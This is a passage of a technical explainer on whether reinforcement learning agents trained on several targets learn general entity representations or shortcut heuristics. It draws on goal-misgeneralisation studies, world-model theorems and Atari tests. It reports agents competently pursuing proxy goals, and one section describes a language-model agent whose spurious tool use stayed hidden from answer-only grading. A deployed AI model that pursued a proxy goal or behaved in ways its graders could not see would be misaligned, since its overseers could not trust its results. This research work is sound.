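# Do reinforcement learning agents trained on several targets learn general representations of entities, or memorised heuristics?

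## What the question asks and why reward cannot answer it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores what happened. Over many attempts, training changes the agent so that it tends to collect more reward. Researchers mostly study this in games and simulated rooms, many of which contain several things that matter at once, such as coloured keys that open different doors, boxes that the agent has to push into place, or enemies in an arcade game.

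An agent that handles all its targets may have learned to represent each one as a thing with a place and a role, or it may have learned rules that work in the situations it trained on and fail elsewhere. Its training reward can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires testing the agent in new situations and examining its internals.

### From pixels to actions

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a very simple task. Each attempt, or episode, takes place in a new 8 by 8 maze that contains a goal object such as a red cross. At each step, the agent receives a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and moves up, down, left or right. Reaching the object earns a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other step earns -0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the object. The agent receives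 no description of the goal, so it can learn about red crosses only from the pixels and the rewards.

The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The policy in these agents is a neural network, called the policy network, that turns an observation into a probability for each action. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input.

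*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern of weights at every position in the image. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 parallel grids of 16 by 16 cells, or 32,768 values for each image. Each grid is called a channel, and each of its cells corresponds to a place in the maze. A channel with high values wherever there is cheese and low values elsewhere is in effect a map of the cheese, but the reward does not require the network to have one.

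Most of these agents learn by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). After a batch of episodes, PPO compares the return that followed each action with a prediction from an estimator called the critic. It raises the probability of actions that did better than predicted and lowers the probability of those that did worse. The reward depends only on what the agent did and what followed, so two networks that take the same actions for different reasons earn the same reward.

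Researchers usually guard against rote learning by testing agents on new levels, where a level is one particular layout of the game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games built for this purpose. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train agents on some and hold back others. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. With small sets, the agents did far better on the training levels than on new ones in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

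### From memorised levels to a shared code

An entity is a distinct thing in the task that matters to reward, such as a key, a box, an enemy or a goal object. A multi-entity task requires the agent to deal with two or more entities that differ in kind, role or position. Examples include fetching a blue key before a green one and pushing four identical boxes, which differ only in position, onto four targets. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats the state of such a task as the combined states of its entities, so every added entity multiplies the number of possible situations. Self-driving cars and robots that handle objects face the same growth.

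In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) define a representation as the function that converts observations into the features that the rest of the agent uses. They call a representation good if it transfers, meaning it speeds up learning on later tasks. Their example is an agent that picks up objects in a room where new objects keep arriving. If the agent already has features for "red" and for "cup", it can describe a red cup it has never seen.

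A general entity representation is an internal code for an entity that keeps its meaning across layouts and contexts, that the network uses to choose actions, and that extends to new cases. An agent can meet one of these conditions without the others. Even with perfect information about where everything is, it can still respond in ways tied to particular places. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the type, position and velocity of every object in a set of Atari games, so they didn't have to find objects in pixels. When positions are given in screen coordinates, a cauldron five pixels to the player's right is a different input at every spot on the screen, and the agent has to learn the same response again at each. Agents given screen coordinates lost about 30% of their score on altered versions of the games.

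The opposite of a general representation is a memorised heuristic, a rule that relies on regularities in the training situations and fails when they no longer hold. Heuristics vary in how much they cover, and the crudest is to memorise levels. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, and the agents became competent over the first several. Shuffling the sequence showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

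A fixed order or route is a broader heuristic, in which the agent visits things in the sequence that training required, whether or not the current situation requires it. In *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a University of Cape Town thesis on the key-collecting game Heist, the agent took the blue key first about 93% of the time, even when there were no locks left to open.

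Shortcuts are heuristics that rely on a cue that accompanied the right answer in training but wasn't the reason it was right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a running and jumping game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

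A detector for each entity type is more general still. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels have activations that follow the cheese around the maze. Such a detector can work in layouts the agent has never seen, but it gives no information about entities of a new type. A code shared by all entities would cover new types. Veerapaneni (2019), in *Entity Abstraction in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describes entity abstraction as processing every entity with the same function, and the resulting system handled more blocks than it had met in training. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, trained agents with 3 objects that then managed similar tasks with more than 10. Both groups designed their systems to treat objects separately, so these results establish that a shared code can work, but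 not whether an ordinary network would learn one.

Memorised levels, fixed orders and shortcut cues all count as memorised heuristics. A separate detector for each entity type counts as a general representation if it works in new layouts and the network uses it, though it covers only the types it was trained on. A shared code that extends to new entities is a general representation in the full sense. One agent can combine several of these, so the answer to the report's question can be "both". For example, an agent might use a good detector to find each key but visit the keys in a fixed order.

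### Three keys on a 5 by 5 grid

An agent and three keys, one blue, one green and one red, occupy separate squares of a 5 by 5 grid. The agent can start on any of 25 squares, which leaves 24 for the blue key, 23 for the green and 22 for the red, so there are 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 = 303,600 arrangements. A policy that memorised the right move for each arrangement would need 303,600 entries. Four location maps, one for the agent and one for each key, can represent every arrangement with only 4 × 25 = 100 cells. A fourth key raises the totals to 6,375,600 arrangements and 125 cells. *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control* (2022) makes the same kind of saving central to its designs. It proposes networks that can attend to one object at a time, which reduces the number of situations they effectively have to learn.

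This arithmetic is a reason to doubt that a network would perform well by acting as a lookup table. It's a much weaker reason to expect the network to learn one map per key, because simpler policies exist.

Suppose a panel beside the grid shows the colour of the key the agent should grab next. The agent can move in four directions or grab the key on its square. Grabbing the correct key gives a reward of +1, and grabbing any other ends the episode. In every training level, the panel shows blue, then green, then red. The blue key is also the brightest on the screen, and the red key is the dimmest.

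Under one policy, the agent reads the colour on the panel, looks up the location map for that colour, takes a shortest route to the key and grabs it. Under another, the agent ignores the panel and always goes to grab the brightest key left on the grid. Brightness is the shortcut cue, so the agent collects the keys in a fixed order. This second policy needs only two maps, one for the agent and one for the brightest remaining key, so 50 cells are enough.

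If the two policies break ties between equally short routes in the same way, they take identical actions in all 303,600 arrangements and earn 3 points every time. Testing them on held-out layouts would not distinguish them, since both work in every layout, but changing the colour order does. If the panel's order is green-blue-red, the map policy still earns 3 points, while the brightness policy takes the blue key first, which ends the episode with 0 points. Over the six possible orders, the map policy averages 3 points and the brightness policy averages two thirds of a point. The brightness policy earns 3 for the trained order, 1 for blue-red-green, and 0 for the four orders that start with a colour other than blue.

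The whole scale can be laid out on this grid. These are idealised policies, and a trained network is likely to be messier.

| What the agent has learned | New layout, trained order | New order | Panel asks for a new purple key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised levels | fails | fails | fails |
| Fixed order, each key found by colour | works | fails | fails |
| Brightest key first | works | fails | works only if purple is the brightest key left |
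| A detector for each trained colour, selected by the panel | works | works | fails |
| One code for any key, matched to the panel | works | works | works |

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the general form of the problem. They distinguish the true goal $R$, the reward that the designer intends, from a proxy goal $\tilde R$, another reward function that favours similar behaviour in most of training. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under goal $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal there for the proxy is optimal for the true goal too:

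$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A non-distinguishing level gives no training signal against optimal pursuit of the proxy. On the grid, the true goal is "grab the key on the panel" and the proxy is "grab the brightest key first". Every training level is non-distinguishing, so adding more layouts in the same order would not provide that signal.

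Including a few levels that distinguish the goals may not be enough either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and let training stop once the average return is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. They prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than $\varepsilon$, some policy within that margin still pursues the proxy. If 1% of the training levels had a shuffled order and training could stop within 1% of the best score, the brightness policy would score well enough for training to stop.

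The theorem shows that such a policy can get through, but not how often training produces one. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), that depends on the system's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that the network and its training procedure favour, and on accidents such as the random starting weights.

### A wrong goal or a missed entity

When an agent fails out of distribution, in situations unlike those it trained on, it can fail incompetently or competently. In goal misgeneralisation, the competent kind of failure, the agent skilfully pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the training reward was correct. For example, the brightness policy navigates well and grabs cleanly but goes after the wrong key.

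Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit several coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they left the view alone and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent moved skilfully around the obstacles and kept following the new bot as negative rewards accumulated.

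To draw this distinction, Langosco and colleagues calculated whether a given path through a small gridworld was more probable under a mixture of policies that seek some goal or under a mixture of arbitrary, unoptimised policies. They combined this comparison with prior odds to get the probability that the path was goal-directed. That probability was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's former location, the same as for the path of a policy that always found the goal. It was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck from a new starting point. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, and it classifies behaviour but doesn't determine what the network represents. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require an internal representation of a goal.

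That gap matters for questions about entities, because an agent that walks past a key may have failed to perceive it, or may have perceived it and headed elsewhere. In some mazes, the network with the eleven cheese channels goes to the top-right corner, where the cheese lay during training, instead of to the cheese. One might conclude from its path alone that it had not seen the cheese. To separate the two cases, researchers use probes (small classifiers that read a property from the activations) and causal interventions (deliberate changes to activations or weights that test whether behaviour changes as a result).

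The question matters in practice because the two kinds of agent differ systematically in how they behave in new situations. Brown and Young trained agents to pursue a single object at a time, then put them in mazes with two objects, where the training reward had never constrained which one to choose. In about 90% of held-out pairs, one score per object correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, and shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent's unintended preferences can thus be fairly consistent. They can also do more damage than incompetence. Shah and colleagues' agent got a clearly negative score by following the wrong bot, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

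The problem seen in the brightness policy also appears in current language-model agents, which people might actually deploy. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to answer factual questions, which call for web search, and mathematical ones, which call for running code. In one condition they attached a tag resembling a web-index label to every factual question. The tag carried no information about which tool a question needed. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, the trained agent then called the search tool in 0.9% of cases without the tag and 40.1% with it. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so anyone who graded only the final answers would have missed the change. The setting is artificial, and code-related tags on the mathematics questions, where the agent made little progress in training, produced no comparable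 effect.

The right fix also depends on the fault. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world changes and one of what earns reward. Improving the world model should reduce failures caused by incompetence. But if the reward model is biased, improving the world model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more skilfully towards the wrong goal.

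## The case that several targets force a general representation

On the three-key grid, four location maps served the same purpose as 303,600 memorised entries. This difference grows with the number of targets and layouts, and it is the simplest reason to expect training on several targets to move a network towards a general representation.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) applies the same reasoning to decisions. A network might receive $D$ quantities, such as the amounts of food and water on offer, and have to decide whether some sum of them is above zero. Each quantity can enter the sum with a plus sign, with a minus sign or not at all. This gives $(3^D-1)/2$ different decisions, leaving out the empty sum and counting a sum and its negative as one. A network with a separate mechanism for each decision would need 121 mechanisms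 for five quantities, and the number roughly triples with each added quantity. A network that encodes the five quantities themselves can compute every sum from them.

Training doesn't necessarily find the simplest solution, so this argument shows at most a tendency toward general representations. Two lines of theory lead to a stronger claim, that any agent competent at enough goals or tasks must contain certain information.

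### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. It argues against Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour needs no internal one. The question matters for agents trained with PPO because their training objective doesn't include predicting what will happen next in the game.

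The theorem concerns an environment with a finite set of states and at least two actions. On the three-key grid, a state would be one arrangement of the agent and the keys. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that transition probabilities (the chance that an action in one state leads to another given state) stay the same over time, and that every state is reachable from every other. The grid meets this last condition only if the game generates a new layout when an episode ends, because collected keys don't otherwise come back.

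A basic goal is a set of states and actions that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence, whose length is called its depth, and "or" can join several sequences into one composite goal. For example, "grab the green key and then the blue one, or grab the red one" is a composite goal of depth 2.

The agent is a policy that takes in a goal along with the history so far and picks an action. It counts as general if, for every composite goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less,

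$$P(\psi\text{ achieved}\mid\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\psi\text{ achieved}\mid\pi')$$

The failure rate $\delta$ limits how far an agent can fall short of the best possible performance. An agent with $\delta=0.2$ achieves each goal with at least 80% of the highest possible probability. This kind of limit is called a regret bound, and it requires no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training.

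Given such an agent with $n>1$, an experimenter who can only set it goals and watch its choices can estimate every transition probability. If the true value is $p$ and the estimate is $\hat p$, then

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

This bound depends on competence and goal depth only through the product $(n-1)(1-\delta)$, so deeper goals can make up for poor performance. For a transition with probability 0.7, the maximum error is about 0.2 both for a perfect agent tested on goals of depth 11 and for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to $\delta/\sqrt n$ plus a term in $1/n$.

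The guarantee does not hold at depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals one step ahead, nobody can recover even partial information about the transition probabilities from its policy. The guarantee can also be weak for rare transitions, because the error may be large relative to the transition's probability. A capable agent therefore need not have learned about them.

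### Recovering a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose one square of a grid is icy. Moving right from it works with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An experimenter who doesn't know this number can find it by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Both require the agent to visit the icy square five times and try to move right each time. If the agent's first move is "up", it wins when at most $k$ attempts succeed. If its first move is "down", it wins when more than $k$ succeed. The agent can't influence whether an attempt succeeds, so its only decision is which bet to take, and its first move reveals that choice.

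| $k$ | Chance that at most $k$ succeed | Chance that more than $k$ succeed | Better opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 | down |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.969 | down |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.837 | down |
| 3 | 0.472 | 0.528 | down |
| 4 | 0.832 | 0.168 | up |

A perfect agent switches to "up" at $k=4$. With five attempts, that can happen only if the true probability lies between about 0.69 and 0.87. For competent agents, the proof estimates the probability by subtracting a half from the switching point and dividing by the number of attempts, which gives $3.5/5=0.7$. The estimate is exact here by luck, but more attempts narrow the range of possible probabilities.

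An agent with $\delta=0.2$ could already switch at $k=3$, because 0.472 is more than 80% of 0.528, and the estimate would then be 0.5. It couldn't switch at $k=2$, where the bets are too unequal. Incompetence therefore affects the agent's choice only when the bets are close. Five attempts make a goal of depth 11, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening move adds one. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the full transition model.

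Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle longer goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the regret bound didn't hold for any of them, but the recovery still worked on average. This is encouraging for real agents, whose performance also varies between goals, though the test environment was very small.

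### Randomised policies and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent sees everything and never randomises. But many games hide part of the map, and PPO agents usually sample their actions from the network's probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For a randomised agent, the experimenter looks for the $k$ at which the agent's preference between the two openings reverses. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the bets always gets at least half the best available chance, and its choices are uninformative. In an example with a true probability of 0.35, 20 attempts and $\delta=0.2$, the agent has to favour "more than $k$" up to $k=5$ and "at most $k$" from $k=8$. It may favour either at 6 and 7, so the estimate is 0.25,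 0.30 or 0.35.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent has to be good at. One of the original composite goals, "exactly 10 of 20 attempts succeed", joins 184,756 sequences with "or". Goals with only two alternatives, such as "three successes in a row, or five failures in a row", are enough for agents that don't randomise and have a failure rate below one half. The error then falls as $\log n/n$.

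The extension to hidden states holds even when every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. An agent can wander at random until it happens to reach the icy square, and it can complete a goal without noticing. It only has to know which bet is more likely to succeed. The goals also refer to the true states of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities at all. The result might also fail if the agent were penalised for slowness.

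### Separate directions for separate variables

The other line of theory concerns the network's activations. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, use the example of berries that vary in colour and shape. A network's activations for one berry define a point in a space with one axis per unit. If changing the colour always moves the point in one direction and changing the shape always moves it in another, the points for red and blue berries of two shapes form a rectangle, and a classifier that has learned to tell red from blue on one shape works on the other. If each unit instead responds to a particular combination of colour and shape, the points don't form a rectangle, and the classifier has to learn the distinction again for each shape. Johnston and Fusi call the rectangular arrangement abstract, and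 machine-learning researchers often call it disentangled.

In their main experiment, each stimulus had five underlying variables. One network scrambled these into a code in which about 4% of the units were active at a time. A second network used this code to determine, for several random boundaries at once, which side the stimulus lay on. The researchers then fitted a simple readout on half the range of stimuli and tested it on the other half.

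When the second network was trained on only one question, its activations collapsed onto a single dimension. With 8 questions, a readout for a new yes-or-no category was over 90% correct in the half it hadn't been trained on. With 9, a readout of the variables' exact values explained over 80% of their variation in that half, although the network had been trained only on yes-or-no answers.

The explanation is a geometric version of the economy argument. The answers to $P$ questions about $D$ variables vary mostly along $\min(P,D)$ dimensions, so ten questions about five variables can share five directions. Training strengthens those directions because they reduce the error on many questions at once. Questions with nothing in common have no directions to share. Johnston and Fusi tested this by dividing the stimulus space into cells and assigning answers to the cells at random, and the separate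 code didn't emerge. It did emerge when they mixed more than 45 of these random questions with 15 ordinary ones.

*On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) had already reported that sharing weights between supervised tasks "seems to encourage disentanglement". Vafidis and colleagues turned the tendency into a theorem. Suppose a key lies at an unknown point and the network gets $t$ noisy glimpses of it, whose average is $\mu$. The network has to say on which side of several lines the key lies. With noise, the best answer is a probability, close to 50% if $\mu$ is near the line and close to 0% or 100% if it is far away. A correct probability therefore gives away a distance:

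$$c_i\cdot\mu=b_i+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt t}\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat Y_i)$$

Line $i$ contains the points $x$ with $c_i\cdot x=b_i$, where $c_i$ has length 1. $\hat Y_i$ is the network's answer, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Let $\sigma/\sqrt t=0.1$. One question is whether $x_1>0$, and the network outputs a probability of 84.1%. This puts the mean one standard deviation above zero, so $\mu_1=0.1$. Another question is whether $0.6x_1+0.8x_2>0$, and the network outputs 97.7%, which corresponds to two standard deviations. So $0.6\mu_1+0.8\mu_2=0.2$, and $\mu_2=0.175$. A network that answers both questions correctly must therefore contain the key's vertical position, even though neither question asked for it.

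The theorem requires at least as many tasks as variables, task boundaries that together depend on every variable, and some noise. Without noise, a perfect answer is always 0 or 1 and shows only which side of the boundary the input is on. If the network's outputs pass through an S-shaped function, as is common, a weighted sum of activations can recover each variable. With many more random tasks than variables, the directions that represent different variables become perpendicular.

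Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update their activations with each new input, on 24 questions about two variables. They fitted a readout on three quadrants of the space and tested it on the fourth, where it explained 96% of the variation, compared with 97% when it was fitted on all four. Small transformers did well with as few as two tasks. Single units usually responded to both variables, so looking for one unit per variable would not have revealed that the networks represented them separately.

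All of those networks learned from correct answers. Johnston and Fusi obtained the only one of these results that used reinforcement learning. They rewarded a network for its responses and trained a separate critic for each task. The network learned the tasks less reliably than the supervised networks did, and it didn't learn some of them in the time allowed. It still developed the separate code when there were five variables and about ten tasks. This is evidence that reward alone can produce such a code, but the network was classifying stimuli and didn't have to plan a route or collect a series of objects.

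### From a transition model to an entity code

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses that range from predictive models to video generators. Richens and colleagues use the term for a model that predicts the next state, which they distinguish from a representation of the current state. A code for a key's location would be part of the representation of the current state, so their theorem is less closely related to the question about entities than the term suggests.

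A transition model can also be one huge table. The three-key grid has 303,600 starting arrangements and five actions, so the table would need 1,518,000 rows for the starting arrangements alone. Nothing in it would mark that two rows involve the same blue key. An agent that planned perfectly from this table would still satisfy the theorem, which requires the information but not any particular form. The case for a general representation therefore also needs the economy argument, to show that a code organised around keys is more likely than a table.

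The theorem also doesn't show where in the network the model is. Richens and colleagues reply that a sufficiently capable agent's activations must encode the model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This holds only for the activations over all inputs taken together. On a single query, the activations only have to determine one choice. The rest of the model can stay in the weights, so a probe applied to a single game state may not detect it. Richens and colleagues also state that they proved that a model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

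They have a good reason to start from behaviour. A researcher trains a probe with labels, so it can be unclear whether the structure it finds was in the agent or came from the probe. Their procedure needs no labels and works for any agent that meets the bound. They acknowledge that if an agent knows a great deal about its world but plans badly, their method may miss knowledge that a probe could find.

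The larger difficulty is that the theorem assumes a general agent, and the brightness policy from the three-key grid is not one. When asked to collect the green key first, it always takes the blue one, so its failure rate on that goal is 1. Many game-playing agents don't receive a goal as input at all. The theorem establishes what an agent must contain if it can pursue many goals, but not whether training on several targets produces such an agent. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof requires competence at only a small set of simple goals, so reducing regret across varied training tasks could build a model that supports many other tasks. This helps if the training tasks vary, but a fixed order of targets amounts to one long goal repeated in different layouts.

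The theorem also assumes a fixed environment, so it doesn't cover a purple key that never appeared in the set of states. Richens and colleagues say that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt covers agents that adapt to changed environments, and that these agents need strictly more knowledge, including which variables cause which.

### One target at a time, in a fixed order

The multi-task argument comes closer to supporting entity codes, but it depends heavily on what varies in training. Vafidis and colleagues trained networks on two strongly correlated variables. The readout worked well in unfamiliar regions at correlations up to 0.97, but much worse at a correlation of 1. The key locations on the three-key grid vary independently, so the argument gives some reason to expect a code for them. But the panel colour always matches the colour of the brightest remaining key, so their correlation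 is exactly 1 and the argument gives no reason to expect the network to separate them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem shows why adding a few levels with a shuffled order may not be enough. Vafidis and colleagues' multi-task theorem doesn't remove that problem, because they prove it for networks that answer every question optimally, and errors in the answers carry over into the network's representation.

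Agents also usually pursue one target at a time. In another experiment, Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two tasks, with a cue indicating which one to perform. In one task the network judged which of two streams of evidence was stronger, and in the other it judged whether their sum was above zero. The network developed a separate mechanism for each task in a different region of its activation space, and the two underlying variables could no longer be read out. The panel on the grid is the same kind of cue. The experiment used only two tasks, but it shows that a network can learn separate rules even when a shared code would be more efficient.

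Vafidis and colleagues answer that their theory requires competence at many tasks, however acquired, and that the tasks don't have to run in parallel. They also trained a network on straight and curved boundaries in alternating batches, and the separate code survived. This experiment is weaker support than it seems, because the network with the cue also trained on alternating batches. Johnston and Fusi provide more relevant evidence. They gave a network the correct answer to only one question for each stimulus, and it still developed the separate code, but needed 11 to 14 tasks instead of 8 or 9. That network had no cue and produced answers to all the questions every time. Johnston and Fusi also suggest, but didn't test, that predicting the consequences of one's actions may amount to many tasks at once. If so, an agent trained to make such predictions could get the benefit without many separate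 rewards.

Which variables a network separates also depends on what its tasks require. On an open grid, the best move towards a key depends on where the key is relative to the agent. The agent and three keys have eight absolute coordinates, but the keys' positions relative to the agent need only six, so the argument gives no reason to expect a map of absolute positions. Johnston and Fusi similarly predict that if an animal's tasks use three of five variables, only those three should become abstract.

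Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem assumes a fixed list of variables. A fourth key adds two new coordinates, and the theorem does not imply that the network will treat them like the coordinates of the first three. The argument therefore supports a detector for each trained key more strongly than one code for any key. The best evidence for a more general code comes from an experiment by Johnston and Fusi. They trained a network on questions about the position and other continuous features of objects in images, then tested it on kinds of object it had never seen. The code carried over fully for simple two-dimensional shapes, but for chairs only coarse distinctions carried over, not exact values. Each image contained a single object, so the network never had to keep track of which position belonged to which object.

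## The case that agents learn heuristics that happen to work

Training rewards any rule that works on the training levels. If two cues always coincide on those levels, the reward is the same whether or not the network separates them, and the multi-task argument gives no grounds to expect that it will. The economy argument can be a reason to expect the heuristic, as it was for the brightness policy on the three-key grid.

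Langosco and colleagues tested what an agent does when two features that always occurred together in training are separated. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training mazes had given colour no advantage over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the training procedure. Agents can also prefer shape to colour, as they generally did in Brown and Young's mazes.

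Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, which may be because its features are simpler or because the agent encounters it more often than the reward. They cite earlier work by Singh and others that found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy. When training is limited, a heuristic can therefore be better to learn than the intended goal, provided that the situations don't change.

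### Keys and Chests

An early experiment with several kinds of entity is Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues adapted from the key-collecting game Heist and presented in 2022. The agent picks up a key by touching it, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

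In the test mazes, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half. Occasionally an agent started trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and continued for the rest of the episode. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

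A short calculation shows why training could not have corrected this. Another key is useful only if the agent holds fewer keys than there are unopened chests. Suppose a training maze has $n$ keys and $2n$ chests, and the agent has opened $o$ chests and holds $k$ keys. Every opened chest used up a key, so $k+o\le n$, and the number of unopened chests is

$$2n-o\;\ge\;2n-(n-k)\;=\;n+k\;>\;k$$

Every key left in the maze is therefore always useful during training. In a test maze with 8 keys and 4 chests, the remaining keys are useless once the agent has picked up four.

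PPO's credit assignment plausibly explains how keys became attractive in themselves. If a new key usually leads to an opened chest 20 steps later, and $\gamma=0.99$, picking it up adds about $0.99^{20}\approx0.82$ to the expected return. The critic learns to predict this increase, and PPO reinforces the actions that produce it. A critic trained only where keys are scarce has no examples in which the increase should be zero.

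The mistake is easier to see in the agent's route than in its score, because it can have surprisingly little effect on the score. If collecting the four surplus keys takes 40 steps, the reward for the last chest shrinks to about 67% of what it would have been, but the agent can still open every chest.

The experiment is good evidence that the agent learned a bad rule, but not that it lacks a representation of keys. It can evidently find keys, since it collects every one in an unfamiliar maze. Its attempts to reach the inventory suggest that it responds to anything that looks like a key, without distinguishing a key it already has from one it could fetch.

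### The paddle that follows the ball

Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish shortcut goals, such as collecting keys, from shortcut policies, in which an agent may pursue the right goal but rely on the wrong cue. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a shortcut policy in Pong, one of the simplest and most studied Atari games.

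In Pong, the agent and a computer-controlled opponent each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. The first side to reach 21 points wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. The opponent follows a simple program that moves its paddle up when the ball is above the paddle and down when the ball is below it, so the opponent's paddle closely tracks the ball's height.

To return the ball, the agent must move its paddle to the right height. It can work out that height from the ball, which is only a few pixels across, or from the opponent's paddle, which is much larger. Both cues work throughout training, and the reward is the same whichever one the agent uses.

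Researchers can separate the cues by editing the game's memory while it runs. One memory cell holds the ball's horizontal velocity. Whenever that cell shows that the ball is moving towards the agent, the modified game overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value. The opponent then stands still until the ball turns round, while the ball behaves as before. Suppose the ball will arrive at height 80 while the opponent's paddle is stuck at 30. An agent that follows the ball goes to 80 and returns it, but an agent that copies the paddle goes to 30 and misses.

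Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on several kinds of agent. The PPO agent went from winning by an average of 18 points to losing by an average of 15. Delfosse and colleagues had also made the opponent invisible, and their agent then failed even to catch the ball.

### Why importance maps looked reassuring

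An importance map shows which parts of an image most affect a network's output. For Pong agents, these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the same objects a human player would watch, so an observer could easily conclude that the agents were following the ball.

The maps were misleading because, as Delfosse and colleagues point out, they show which parts of an image matter but not why. One agent might take the ball's height from the ball itself and use the opponent's paddle to anticipate the next shot. Another might take the ball's height from the opponent's paddle and use the ball only to judge when it will arrive. Both agents depend on the ball and both paddles, so both could produce the same map. Freezing the opponent's paddle distinguishes the two agents because it changes one cue without changing the other.

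### Simpler games, lower scores

To find out how common such shortcuts are, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. Most of the variations make the game easier, because a lower score on a harder game could be due to the added difficulty alone. In one variation of Freeway, for example, the player has to get a chicken across a road where all the cars have stopped.

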